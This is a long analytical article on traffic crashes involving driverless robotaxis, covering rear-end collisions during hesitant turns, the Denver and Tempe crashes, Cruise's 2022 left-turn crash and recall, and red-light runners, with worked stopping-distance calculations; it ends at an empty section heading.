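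Start-and-stop crashes are the most common kind of turning crash in the Wisconsin data. Andriola and colleagues found that rear-end collisions made up 89% of automated cars' right-turn crashes and 83% of their left-turn crashes, which is about 65 crashes, or 12% of the study's total. Among human drivers, angle collisions were the most common type, at 60.7% of right-turn crashes and 68.9% of left-turn crashes.

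The impacts in the published narratives are very light. In one, a Waymo moved off on green and stopped for oncoming traffic, and the car behind touched its bumper at about 5 mph. In the right-turn-on-red crash described earlier, the speed was about 3 mph.

The contrast with human drivers, which Andriola and colleagues attribute partly to hesitation, is probably smaller than it looks because of how they grouped the crashes. The human crash records include a code for the other vehicle's path, and the most common sequences in the human turning groups involve a vehicle arriving from another direction. If a human driver had stopped to wait for a gap and was then hit from behind, the crash would probably have gone into the "stopped" group instead.

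Having fewer angle collisions would also make rear-end collisions a larger share of automated cars' crashes, even if other drivers rear-ended these cars no more often than any others.

It is unclear which company had most of the right-turn crashes. The Wisconsin report's text calls right turns a particular problem for Waymo, but its table attributes 82% of those crashes to Cruise. The text and table disagree in the same way about several other groups of crashes, so one of them probably has the two company names swapped.

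### How much room the driver behind needs

Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed, v, when the one in front brakes to a stop. It covers v²/2b(leader) before stopping, where b is the rate of braking. The car behind travels v·t while its driver reacts, where t is the reaction time, and then v²/2b(follower) while braking. To avoid a collision, the gap between them at the start must be at least:

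v·t + v²/2b(follower) − v²/2b(leader)

At 5 metres per second (11 mph), with the car in front braking at 3 m/s² and the car behind at 4 m/s², a following driver who reacts in 1.2 seconds needs a gap of 6.0 + 3.1 − 4.2 ≈ 5.0 metres. One who takes 2 seconds needs 10.0 + 3.1 − 4.2 ≈ 9.0 metres. The extra 0.8 seconds adds 4 metres, nearly the length of a car.

| Leader's braking, from 11 mph | Gap needed, 1.2-second reaction | Gap needed, 2-second reaction |
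|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² (gentle) | 2.9 m | 6.9 m |
| 3 m/s² | 5.0 m | 9.0 m |
| 5 m/s² (hard) | 6.6 m | 10.6 m |

At 11 mph, a slow reaction matters about as much as the difference between a gentle stop and a hard one. At higher speeds, how hard the car in front brakes matters more, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. If that car brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 3, a driver with a 1.2-second reaction needs 1.7 metres more room at 11 mph but 12 metres more at 30 mph. Abrupt braking is therefore much more dangerous for the driver behind on a fast street than in a slow turn.

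The reports so often describe the driverless car as stationary because it can stop just before it is hit. Braking at 3 m/s² from 11 mph, it stops in 1.7 seconds. A driver following 5 metres behind at the same speed, who takes 2 seconds to react, will hit it about 1.8 seconds after it starts braking, while still travelling at 11 mph. The driverless car has then been stationary for about a sixth of a second, so the company can correctly report that it had stopped.

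When both cars start from rest, the speeds are even lower. If they are waiting 2 metres apart and the front car rolls forward 3 metres before stopping again, the driver behind has 5 metres to travel before hitting it. A driver who pulls away gently, at 0.5 m/s², while looking left for cross traffic will cover that distance in about 4.5 seconds and arrive at 5 mph, much like the driver in the Wisconsin narrative. That is ample time to notice a stopped car, so a crash like this happens only if the driver isn't looking ahead.

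### Denver, August 2026

Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* gives the fullest account of the three-vehicle crash at West 8th Avenue and Delaware Street in Denver at about 2:30 p.m. on August 27, 2026. An empty Waymo and the car behind it had both stopped when a third vehicle hit that car and pushed it into the Waymo. Nobody was seriously injured. Denver police had no record of an earlier Waymo crash in the city, where the service hadn't yet opened to the public.

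Waymo says its car stopped for a pedestrian who was waiting at the kerb ramp and then crossed safely. The two human drivers said it had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and one told CBS they hadn't seen anyone crossing. Both accounts could be honest, since a driver one or two cars back can easily miss somebody standing at the kerb. The intersection has no stop sign or painted crosswalk there, but Westword notes that Colorado drivers must yield to pedestrians at intersections whether or not the crosswalk is marked.

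Police cited the third driver for following too closely and said there was "no indication that the Waymo vehicle caused the crash". The middle driver managed to stop, which supports the police's conclusion because it means the Waymo left that driver enough room.

It isn't clear how abruptly the Waymo stopped. When one car brakes suddenly, the drivers behind may have to brake harder. Suppose all three cars were doing 30 mph and the Waymo braked at 3 m/s². If the middle driver reacted late and had to brake at 5 m/s², the third driver, with a 1.2-second reaction time, would have needed a gap of about 21 metres instead of 9. An unexpected stop can therefore contribute to a crash between two cars further back, though the third driver is still responsible for keeping enough distance. Data from the Waymo would show how hard it braked and whether anyone was at the kerb.

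A reporter who rode in a Denver Waymo that month described a milder version of the same thing. Axios (2026) reports that the car stopped for a woman who seemed ready to cross outside a crosswalk, and oncoming traffic stopped too. She waved the Waymo on twice, and when it still didn't move, she threw up her hands and crossed.

### Tempe, September 2025

An 18-year-old motorcyclist died in Tempe, Arizona, after a crash at 1:21 a.m. on September 14, 2025. According to Waymo's federal report, an empty Waymo was heading north in the rightmost lane with its right turn signal on. It was slowing to turn into a parking lot and yielding to a pedestrian crossing the driveway entrance. The motorcycle, traveling behind it in the same lane, hit its rear left corner. The rider fell into the road to the left of the Waymo, where a car in the next lane hit him and drove on.

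Tempe Police's *Timeline Shows 19-Year-Old at Tempe Tavern Before Fatal Hit-and-Run* (2025) identifies that car as a white Chevrolet Camaro and puts the two impacts seconds apart. Its driver, a 19-year-old who had spent more than two hours at a bar that evening, turned herself in several hours later. She faced a felony charge for failing to stop after a fatal collision. Police have since submitted charges and say she struck and killed the rider, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Charges submitted in deadly Tempe hit-and-run crash*.

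Waymo's report gives its car's speed as 8 mph but doesn't give the motorcycle's. If the motorcycle was doing 35 mph, it was closing at 27 mph, or 12 metres per second. A rider who took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 5 m/s² would have had to start reacting about 33 metres behind the Waymo to avoid hitting it. The damage to the Waymo's left corner suggests that the rider saw the car late and tried to go round it, though that is a guess.

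Neither account points to an error by the Waymo. Slowing for a driveway and waiting for someone on the sidewalk is ordinary driving, and the signal was on. The report doesn't include how hard the car braked or how long it had been signalling, both of which affect whether a rider behind had fair warning.

A researcher using the police description could also count this as an intersection crash, because the police located it by the nearest cross street, although the Waymo was turning into a parking lot and not at an intersection. The federal record lists a fatality in a crash between a motorcycle and a Waymo making a right turn, and it mentions the Camaro only in the narrative.

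### Watching driverless cars yield

Crash reports rarely show how a driverless car behaved in the seconds before it yielded, so researchers have had to film the cars to study hesitation. Alam and colleagues scored California's reports at 0.97 on average for the broad circumstances of a crash but only 0.48 for the fine detail of how road users interacted.

In a 2023 study, Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen analysed 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos, mostly by enthusiasts riding in self-driving cars. The cars had particular trouble recognising when to yield and when somebody was yielding to them, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023).

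In one video, a family of four stood at the kerb of a residential street with no crosswalk. The car slowed and the parents waved it on, but it stopped beside them for 11 seconds. When they gave up waiting and began to cross, it started moving, and they jumped back onto the sidewalk. Brown later wrote in *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, published in The Conversation, that stopping in the road was the most common response to an unusual situation in the team's recordings.

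The study describes in detail how these encounters go wrong, but it can't establish how often they do, because people are more likely to upload a strange ride than an ordinary one and the researchers chose to examine a small number of scenes closely. The software has also changed a great deal since.

Brown has since filmed driverless cars at American four-way stops, and Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes a similar problem. The cars stop and then take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they start just as another car does, and the hesitation and false start repeat. Human drivers avoid this by responding to one another's small signals within a fraction of a second. The article gives no counts or waiting times, so readers can't tell from it how often this happens.

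In the Wisconsin crash data, 25% of the automated cars that another vehicle hit while they were slowing down were at stop-controlled intersections, compared with 0.3% in the matching group of human-driven vehicles. Andriola and colleagues suggest that the cars have difficulty with the rules at these intersections. It seems at least as likely that the drivers behind expected a rolling stop when the cars made a full one. Differences in coding may explain some of the gap, but a gap of more than eightyfold is hard to attribute to coding or exposure alone.

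Driverless cars seem much less hesitant when a traffic light determines who goes. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used high-resolution helicopter video of driverless cars, filmed around Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler in January 2023, to time cars going straight on as queues cleared at green lights. A driverless car crossed the reference line about 2 seconds after the human driver ahead of it, with hardly any variation. There were only seven such cases, but they fit the idea that driverless cars have trouble negotiating with people, not pulling away.

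### How people drive around them

Whether a sudden stop leads to a crash depends partly on how closely the vehicle behind is following. Researchers usually measure this as headway, the time between one vehicle and the next passing the same point. At 11 mph, cutting the headway by half a second shortens the gap by 2.5 metres, half of the 5 metres worked out above.

Several studies have found that people follow automated cars at shorter headways than they follow other human drivers. Wen, Jian and He (2023), for example, found this in data that Waymo released for research. A common explanation is that drivers change their behaviour when they recognise an automated car, perhaps because they trust it to drive smoothly. *Beyond behavioural change* used data from Lyft's cars to test that explanation and two alternatives, and found that all three contributed to the shorter headways. How steadily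 and uniformly the car in front drives also affects headway, so some people may follow an automated car more closely without deciding to.

Drivers also seem to leave less room when they pull in front of a driverless car. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, 2026) searched 25,906 recordings from Waymo's cars for drivers changing lanes ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 cases ahead of a Waymo and 3,172 ahead of a human driver. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of a human driver. In cases at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

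A Waymo has to slow down when it turns or yields, and it may be hit from behind if the following driver doesn't notice. In 22 of the Wisconsin crashes, the driver behind failed to stop in time.

Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may exploit a car they know will give way, or they may have learned that its braking is reliable and adjusted their sense of what is safe. They think a difference in speed gives some support to exploitation, since drivers who pulled in ahead of a Waymo were typically 6.9 km/h faster than it, against 3.8 km/h when the car behind had a human driver. But a faster car in front is pulling away, so its driver can reasonably accept a shorter gap. The shortest gaps, under 5 metres, were also less common ahead of a Waymo (9.1% against 14.4%), which doesn't look like drivers taking advantage.

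The measurements are also inconsistent. The study defines minimum distance as the smallest separation during the lane change, so it can't be larger than the gap when the car enters the lane. But the median minimum distance ahead of a Waymo is 12.10 metres, while the median gap is 7.58 metres. At least one of these figures must not match its stated definition.

Zhang and colleagues found that short headways and abrupt braking were underrepresented in Waymo's released data compared with their own helicopter footage. They suspect the cause is Waymo's processing, which smooths out each vehicle's movements. This is a reason for caution in any study that uses the data to examine how people respond when a driverless car stops suddenly, because such a study depends on those events.

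Some automated driving software leaves very long gaps. In 120 test runs of Autoware, a free driving system that researchers and companies can build on, the car never followed the one ahead by less than 5.5 seconds, and the median gap was 8.5 seconds. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) treats anything above 2.2 seconds as longer than normal. The car also started moving 1.9 to 2.9 seconds after the one ahead did. It never hit anything, but in a city, other drivers would keep pulling into gaps that long. Robotaxi companies don't use Autoware, so the result shows only that some systems are too cautious.

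### Caution, inattention or surprise

The start-and-stop crashes have three plausible explanations: the driverless car stopped unnecessarily, the driver behind wasn't looking, or that driver was looking but didn't expect the stop. Andriola and colleagues mention versions of all three from earlier studies but don't test them against the 555 crashes in their data.

The published narratives give little evidence that the cars stopped needlessly. A driver turning left has to yield to oncoming traffic, and it is normal to wait partway into the intersection for a gap. Drivers are also legally required to stop for somebody in a crosswalk. But Waymo wrote these narratives, and a company is unlikely to report that its car stopped for no reason. The narratives also leave out how far the car had moved and how hard it braked.

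Inattention is the explanation that best fits the low speeds. A driver who starts from rest a few metres behind a stopped car and hits it at 3 or 5 mph has usually had several seconds to see it. Human drivers also hit one another this way, particularly on right turns, when the driver behind sees the car ahead move off and then looks left. If inattention were the whole explanation, driverless cars would be hit about as often per turn as cars driven by people, but nobody has published a rate per turn for either.

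The Wisconsin researchers say that automated cars violate expectancy by hesitating in permissive turns, meaning that the hesitation surprises other drivers. People look away when they think they know what will happen next, so this surprise could turn a moment's inattention into a crash. Researchers could test this by checking whether these crashes become rarer in a city as local drivers get used to the cars, after allowing for changes in the software.

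Hesitation doesn't seem to cause a large excess of the more serious crashes. Teoh and colleagues looked at police-reportable crashes and found no sign that other drivers rear-end Waymo's cars more often than they rear-end human-driven ones. If Waymo's cars have an unusual number of start-and-stop crashes, either most must be too minor to be police-reportable, or fewer rear-end crashes of other kinds must offset them.

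### What more assertive driving gains and costs

If hesitation causes some of these crashes, more assertive driving should prevent them, and there are signs that it has. In the Wisconsin data, which end in 2023, both turning groups made up a smaller share of crashes in the later years, while the share involving cars that had stopped or were slowing stayed about the same. Andriola and colleagues credit changes to the software. They also wonder whether the cars had become too aggressive, because the shares for sideswipes on narrow streets and for hitting objects rose over the same period. Both explanations are speculative, because when one group's share falls, the others together must make up a larger share even if the cars have no more of those crashes.

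A 2025 recall provides firmer evidence that moving out of another vehicle's way can be dangerous. Waymo's software includes features that keep its cars from impeding vehicles with priority. According to the recall report filed with NHTSA, a release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software in some cars that had met a stopped school bus determined that they were blocking another vehicle, and the cars drove on past the bus. The features weren't new and hadn't caused this before. Moving out of the way safely depends on predicting where others want to go, so worse predictions create a danger that simply waiting would avoid.

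The two kinds of mistake also differ in severity. If a car turning at 10 mph hits one going 30 mph at a right angle, their relative speed is about 32 mph. For cars of equal weight, that collision involves some 40 times the energy of a 5 mph bump from behind. A software change that prevented 20 bumps and caused one such crash would do more harm than good, especially if the crash involved a pedestrian. This is a good reason for a company to accept some light rear-end collisions, although the Tempe crash shows that a motorcyclist who hits a car from behind can be killed.

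Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who works with Brown, argues in the Stockholm article that stopping isn't always the safe option. When people make room for a driverless car, she says, it should be able to speed up and take the opportunity. That would have helped the family at the kerb, provided the car had gone when they first waved. They were frightened because it waited and then started moving.

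A driverless car can avoid some false starts without being more assertive, by waiting until its path is clear. In the late-evening crash in San Francisco, the Waymo moved off on green and stopped a moment later for someone in the crosswalk. If it had waited until the pedestrian was clear, the driver behind would have had no movement to follow. Waiting would have meant a few seconds' delay and perhaps a honk. This wouldn't work for left turns on a busy street, where a car that never enters the intersection until the way is clear may sit through several green lights.

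## Turning left across oncoming traffic: the Cruise crash of June 2022

At about 11 p.m. on June 3, 2022, a driverless Cruise car carrying three passengers started a left turn at a San Francisco intersection and braked hard partway across, and an oncoming Toyota Prius hit it. Cruise had received its permit to charge fares the day before (Hope, 2022, *Cruise Updates Software in 80 Robotaxis After Crash*). Most turning crashes in the reports are minor rear-end collisions, but this one happened where the turning car's path crossed that of oncoming traffic.

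*Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (AI Incident Database, 2022) contains Cruise's account to the California DMV. The Cruise car was heading east on Geary Boulevard when it moved into the left-turn lane, signalled, and began turning onto Spruce Street on a green light. A Prius was coming west at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. The Cruise car stopped partway through its turn. The Prius went straight instead of turning right and hit the Cruise car's rear passenger side, damaging the door, panel and wheel.

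Paramedics took one of the Cruise passengers to hospital with non-life-threatening injuries and treated the Prius's driver and rear passenger at the scene, according to police details in *Cruise passenger was taken to hospital following self-driving crash* (2022). Hope gives the number of injured as two, although these details cover three people. The police report put most of the fault on the Prius, but officers issued no citations.

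### The steps of the turn

The Cruise car was making a permissive turn, which the industry usually calls an unprotected left, so it had to yield to oncoming traffic. The software has to detect oncoming vehicles, predict their speeds and paths, and choose a gap long enough to cross, then keep checking whether to continue or stop once the car is moving. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) divides automated driving into 21 behaviours and ranks the unprotected left as the most demanding for safety. In its scheme, the car may enter only if the signal permits it, the oncoming gap is acceptable and nobody is in the crosswalk it will drive over. The turn ends when the car is centred in its new lane and clear of that crosswalk.

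Suppose the car needs 4 seconds to clear the oncoming lanes. A vehicle approaching at 25 mph covers about 45 metres in that time, so it has to be further away than that when the turn begins. At 40 mph the distance is about 72 metres. A vehicle 60 metres away therefore leaves enough time for the turn if it is keeping to a 25 mph limit, because it takes 5.4 seconds to arrive. At 40 mph it arrives in 3.4 seconds, before the car has cleared the lanes.

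In *Field study of gap acceptance by left-turning drivers*, Davis and Swenson cite research showing that drivers have difficulty judging how soon an approaching vehicle will arrive. An automated car has an advantage because its sensors measure distance and speed. Cruise's software seems to have detected that the Prius was speeding, but it was wrong about where the Prius was going.

### What the software expected the Prius to do

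According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), which the company filed with NHTSA that August, the Cruise car was crossing the intersection when its software predicted that the Prius would turn right, directly into the car's path. Both cars would then have been entering the same side of Spruce Street. A safety feature that Cruise called the "reflexive planner" braked hard to avoid a front-end collision and leave the Prius room to turn.

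The prediction fit the lane markings, since a car in that lane was supposed to turn right, but the Prius's speed suggested it wouldn't. A driver can take a tight city corner at perhaps 20 mph. Slowing from 40 mph to 20 at a comfortable 3 m/s² takes about 40 metres, and even hard braking, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, takes about 17 metres. A car still doing 40 mph 17 metres from the corner, about one second away, is almost certainly going straight. Cruise's filings don't show how the Prius's speed changed as it approached, or how far away it was when the Cruise car began its turn, so outsiders can't tell when the software should have changed its prediction or whether the gap was ever long enough.

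Cruise told NHTSA that its car had to decide between two risks and chose the one with the least potential for a serious collision. Whether that was the right choice depends on how likely the Prius was to turn right and how bad each collision would have been. In a simplified example, carrying on leads to a crash only if the Prius turns, and stopping leads to one only if it goes straight. A Prius that had slowed to 20 mph for the corner would have a quarter of the energy it had at 40 mph. If harm is proportional to energy, braking is the better choice only if the right turn is more than 80% likely, because at exactly 80% the two risks are equal (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). So even when a right turn is the most likely outcome, it isn't always likely enough to justify stopping in front of a speeding car. The real figures would differ, and Cruise didn't publish the probabilities its software used.

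The Prius hit the rear of the Cruise car. If the Prius stayed in its lane, as the California report suggests, the front of the Cruise car must already have been past that lane, and another metre or two of movement might have avoided the crash. In the federal filing, however, Cruise wrote that the Prius "suddenly moved out of the right-turn lane". The Prius driver may have been trying to steer behind the Cruise car after it stopped unexpectedly. In that case, the crash might not have happened if the Cruise car had kept moving, but the position of the damage doesn't show how close it was to getting clear.

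### Why stopping halfway can be the worst choice

A car turning left occupies the oncoming lane for a second or two. If it stops there, it blocks the lane, and the gap in traffic is no longer long enough. The oncoming driver, who may have expected the car to clear the lane in time, now has to stop or swerve.

In the example below, the oncoming vehicle is 80 metres away when the 4-second turn begins. If the turning car stops, it stops in the oncoming lane after 2.5 seconds. The oncoming driver keeps a steady speed until that point, then takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes hard.

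| What the turning car does | Oncoming vehicle at 25 mph | Oncoming vehicle at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | No conflict | No conflict |
| Completes the turn | Clears with 3.2 seconds to spare | Clears with 0.5 seconds to spare |
| Stops in the lane | The other driver stops 26 metres short | The other driver hits it at about 32 mph |

A careful driver would have waited for the faster vehicle to pass before turning, but stopping partway through the turn changes a near miss into a collision with the side of the car. An attentive oncoming driver might brake earlier, but it isn't safe to count on that from someone doing 40 mph in a 25 mph zone at night.

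A turning car can stop safely if it does so before it enters the first oncoming lane. At 10 mph it can brake to a halt in about 1.5 metres, plus the distance it travels before the software applies the brakes, so it can abandon the turn until shortly before it reaches that lane. On a wide street it can sometimes stop between lanes if the approaching vehicle is in the far lane and nothing is coming in the near one. Once it can no longer stop clear of oncoming traffic, the software should usually accelerate out of the way unless it has strong evidence that the exit is blocked or that someone is in the crosswalk. The car should check the crosswalk before committing to the turn, because it has no good option if a pedestrian steps out afterward.

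### The recall and the software change

After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area where they operated. Insurance Journal (2022) reported in July that NHTSA had opened a special investigation into a Cruise crash with minor injuries. The agency didn't identify the crash, but the description fits this one.

Cruise installed new software on July 6, 33 days after the crash, and gradually let its cars make the left turns again. The recall followed in late August and covered 80 automated driving systems, all of which Cruise had already updated. It was the second known recall of self-driving software that year. Pony.ai had agreed in March to recall software used in three vehicles after a crash in California (Euronews, 2022).

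Cruise described the recall as voluntary. Its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the company's own version of the filing, says that NHTSA suggested a recall notice as the way to inform the public and that Cruise agreed "in deference to the agency's position". NHTSA then said publicly that the law required the filing because the software had a safety defect. The disagreement matters because Cruise presented the crash as a "singular, exceptional event", while a safety defect in the legal sense could cause another crash.

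The new software improved the system's predictions "in various ways", including in conditions like those on Geary Boulevard. Cruise determined that the updated system would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision. It didn't explain whether the car would have waited, carried on or steered elsewhere, or whether the reflexive planner still worked the same way. It also did not report the cause of the defect in the space provided on the recall form. Better prediction would have helped in this case, but a car that brakes mid-intersection whenever it expects a front-end collision could still crash when another driver does something unlikely.

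Cruise reported only one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. Because chance has a large effect on a count of one, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 22,000 turns to one in several million. The count also leaves out other kinds of incidents, such as cars being struck from behind while waiting to turn. Cruise gave no human rate for comparison.

### How long people and automated cars wait

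*Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019) cites results from a California study of the gaps human drivers accept, which was based on 1,573 observations. The distances below follow from those results.

| Gap accepted by human drivers | Seconds | Distance at 25 mph | Distance at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15th percentile | 4.1 | 46 m | 73 m |
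| Median | 6.0 | 67 m | 107 m |
| 80th percentile | 8.6 | 96 m | 154 m |

About one accepted gap in seven was shorter than 4.1 seconds, which would leave almost no margin if the turn took 4 seconds. Some drivers would have accepted shorter gaps than the ones they took, because a driver who arrives when the road is nearly empty has a long gap available. In the 2019 paper's simulations, an automated car collided with oncoming traffic when it took gaps below 5 seconds, so the researchers made 5 seconds its minimum.

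*Comparison of safety and kinematic patterns of automated vehicles turning left* (Junghans, Krauns and colleagues, 2021) collects several other measurements of human drivers. In one study, drivers making these turns allowed 2.26 seconds between their car and the oncoming one when they were comfortable and 1.50 seconds when they were in a hurry. Adding the comfortable margin to a 4-second turn gives 6.3 seconds, close to the Californian median. In another study, based on simulation, half the drivers accepted a gap of about 5 seconds after rejecting one gap, but about 4 seconds after rejecting fifteen. An automated car accepts shorter gaps as it waits only if its developers program it to, which they might well do to keep it from blocking the turn lane.

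Junghans and colleagues also ran a field trial in Braunschweig, Germany, in the spring of 2019. Cameras above an intersection recorded a Level 3 research car turning left across ordinary traffic, and the researchers compared 27 of its turns with 70 by human drivers at around the same times. The automated car drove very conservatively and left larger margins after its turns than the human drivers did. The trial tested only one car at one intersection, and the car received signal information by radio, so the result may reflect that car's settings more than automation in general.

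A much larger comparison, *Lateral conflict resolution data derived from Argoverse-2* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), uses recordings from automated test cars in six cities. It covers more than 5,000 conflicts at intersections that involved an automated car and 16,000 that didn't. It found no statistically significant difference in how safely or efficiently human drivers dealt with automated cars and with one another. But conflicts took longer to clear when an automated car was involved, especially when it was turning left and let the human driver go first. This suggests that much of the delay comes after the oncoming car has passed, when the road may already be clear. The recordings were selected for unusual and difficult situations, so the delay on an ordinary trip could be smaller.

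Robotaxis in service had the same reputation. Mcity's *Automated Vehicles and Roadmanship* (2022), from the University of Michigan's test centre, reports many complaints in Phoenix and San Francisco that Level 4 cars took too long to turn left. It raises the question of whether a car should wait for a gap of 2 seconds, 5 or even 10. As calculated above, 2 seconds is too short for a turn that takes 4. But a car that always waits for a 10-second gap might not get across a busy street before the light changes.

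In Washington, D.C., overhead cameras filmed automated cars making a series of four left turns at signals. Elayan and Kontar (2025), in *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior*, found that these cars slowed earlier than human drivers when pedestrians or cyclists were near, and usually had a longer time to collision with them, but more often passed within 5 seconds of them. The data contain only 28 automated-car tracks, half of them incomplete, and every complete one follows the same four turns, so a few cars going round the block may account for all of them. Still, the finding is a reason to consider how soon a car passes people during a turn, as well as how early it slows.

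*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* found the same combination in simulated tests of Autoware, a free driving system. Autoware made 273 unprotected left turns and collided in 7 of them. Before the paths crossed, it was "ultra-conservative", the most cautious of five categories, in about two-thirds of the runs, but "aggressive", the least cautious, in a tenth. Its average behaviour would therefore look careful even though a minority of its turns were reckless. It did far worse when another vehicle turned left in front of it, colliding in 56% of runs. The researchers chose many of the test cases because they were difficult, so these percentages aren't crash rates for real roads, and robotaxi companies use other software.

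Caution also varies by company. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) found notable differences between Waymo and Lyft cars at all-way stops, although automated cars in general kept larger safety margins than people did. They warn that this caution can surprise human drivers and create danger. All-way stops differ from left turns on a green light because everyone stops, so no one is approaching at 40 mph.

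### Left turns in the crash reports

Crashes like the one on Geary Boulevard are rare in the records. Of the 322 California crashes that Li and colleagues sorted by scenario, only two were left turns across an oncoming vehicle, and it is unclear from the scenario's name whether the automated car was the one turning.

The other crash data are consistent with this. Over almost ten years, only about seven crashes in the Wisconsin study's left-turn group weren't rear-end collisions. Jang's share for turns across another vehicle's path and Waymo's injury rate for intersection crashes are also well below the human figures. None of these sources gives a crash rate per left turn, and a company can lower its count by planning routes that avoid difficult turns. Avoiding them is sensible, but it means a low count doesn't prove the software is good at making the turn.

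Test-driving records seem to suggest that prediction is still a widespread weakness. Companies testing in California must report disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving or the test driver takes over. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) classified the causes and found that the most common was wrongly predicting what other road users would do, at 19% of reports with a known cause in 2022 and 31% in 2023.

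But nearly all of those came from Apple, which filed 5,982 reports in 2022 and 3,194 in 2023. Khan and colleagues attribute 25% of the 2022 reports and 60% of the 2023 reports to prediction. Those shares amount to about 1,500 and 1,900 reports, more than 95% of the prediction problems in each year. The figures therefore describe Apple's test cars much better than they describe robotaxis. Test drivers also sometimes take over as a precaution, when the software might have handled the situation.

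### Later recalls: needless braking and the wrong side of the line

In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating allegations that Cruise's cars braked hard unexpectedly, and the company eventually issued another recall. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, unexpected braking could increase the risk that a driver following closely would hit the car from behind. Developers can't solve this simply by making the system less likely to brake, because it could then react too late to a real hazard. They have to improve how accurately the system identifies real hazards and predicts where the car will stop.

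A Zoox recall in December 2025 also concerned where a car stopped. On August 26, one of the company's robotaxis made a wide right turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. By December 5, Zoox had found 62 cases of its vehicles unnecessarily crossing a lane line at or near an intersection. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) covers 332 vehicles, including test cars with drivers, and states that none of the crossings led to a collision.

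Zoox found several causes. Its software sometimes mislabelled double-parked vehicles, and a car may need to go round a parked vehicle but should wait behind one in a queue. Sudden changes of route also sent vehicles over the line. In other cases a vehicle tried to avoid blocking cross traffic but did it badly. A car that moves out of one stream of traffic without a clear place to go may stop in front of another stream, which is also the danger when a car abandons a left turn.

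An update on November 7 fixed only some of the problems, and Zoox released another on December 19. Unlike Cruise in 2022, Zoox recalled its software before anyone was hurt. The 62 cases came from about 100 days of monitoring, but Zoox didn't say how many intersections its vehicles crossed in that time or how many of the 62 ended with a vehicle stopped in the path of oncoming traffic.

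## When a human driver runs the light

A driverless car that enters an intersection on green and at a lawful speed can still be hit by a driver who runs the red. Andriola and colleagues put 36 of the 555 automated-car crashes they studied in a group where vehicles crossed paths. In 21 of the 36, the automated car was going straight when another vehicle ran a stop sign or red light and hit it. About three-quarters of the 36 were broadside collisions, and two-thirds happened in the dark. Nearly three-quarters of the matching human crashes happened in daylight, but this difference may only reflect the hours when the automated cars were on the road.

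The researchers conclude that automated cars need to get better at anticipating these violations or responding to them. They cite another driver's violation in 2.2% of the automated cars' crashes, compared with violations in 1.2% of the human ones. These are again shares, not rates per mile, and the numbers are also shaky. Of 555 crashes, 2.2% is about 12, but the report's own table lists 21 with that exact sequence. The automated figure comes from company narratives, while the human one comes from a violations field in police data.

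A bigger problem is that crash reports leave out the red-light runners that the cars avoided. A fleet that encountered 1,000 of them and avoided 990 would file 10 crash reports, the same number as a fleet that encountered 20 and avoided 10.

In one narrative the researchers quote, an Audi rolled through a stop sign and hit the right rear wheel of an automated Lexus test car, which had started braking in response to the Audi's speed and path. The safety driver took over just before the impact. Since the Audi hit the rear wheel, the Lexus must have been nearly clear of its path, and braking may have kept it in the way. The other narrative they quote involves a fire engine with its emergency lights on, which is a different problem because the automated car has to give way even on a green light.

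### How much time there is

Suppose a driver is about to run a red light at 40 mph, and a driverless car with a green light is approaching from the side at 25 mph. A building hides the driver's car until it is 30 metres from the driverless car's path, which it will reach in about 1.7 seconds. If the software reacts in 0.3 seconds, the driverless car travels 3.4 metres before it brakes. Braking at 7 m/s² takes another 8.9 metres, so the driverless car needs about 12 metres to stop.

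The car can avoid a collision from almost anywhere on its approach. If it is more than 12 metres from the red-light runner's path, it can stop in time. If it is closer, it should keep going. In 1.7 seconds it covers nearly 19 metres, enough to carry a car of ordinary length across that path from 12 metres away. A car 8 metres away that brakes as hard as it can will stop across the runner's path, but if it keeps going, it will clear the path with about a third of a second to spare.

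The table gives the positions from which a crash follows even if the car makes the better choice.

| Runner first visible at | No reaction | 1.5-second reaction | 0.3-second reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m (1.7 seconds away) | 12 to 23 m | 12 to 22 m | Almost nowhere |
| 15 m (0.8 seconds away) | 3 to 14 m | 3 to 14 m | 3 to 11 m |

(Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, which adds a metre or so to the stopping distance.)

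With a 30-metre view, a fast reaction removes nearly all of the danger zone, while a typical human reaction removes hardly any. With a 15-metre view, even the fast reaction removes only about a quarter. So the Wisconsin advice to respond better makes sense where the view is reasonably long. Where the view is short, the car would have to slow down before there was any sign of a driver running the light.

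Tests of other driving software show a similar limit. *ReactBench-AD* (2026) inserts hazards into the paths of AI driving models and calculates which ones a car could not avoid by braking at up to 8 m/s². Of the hazards half a second ahead, 22% were unavoidable in one set of scenes and 28% in another. At longer times, none were. The calculation assumes that braking starts instantly, so any real system would do somewhat worse.

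### San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix

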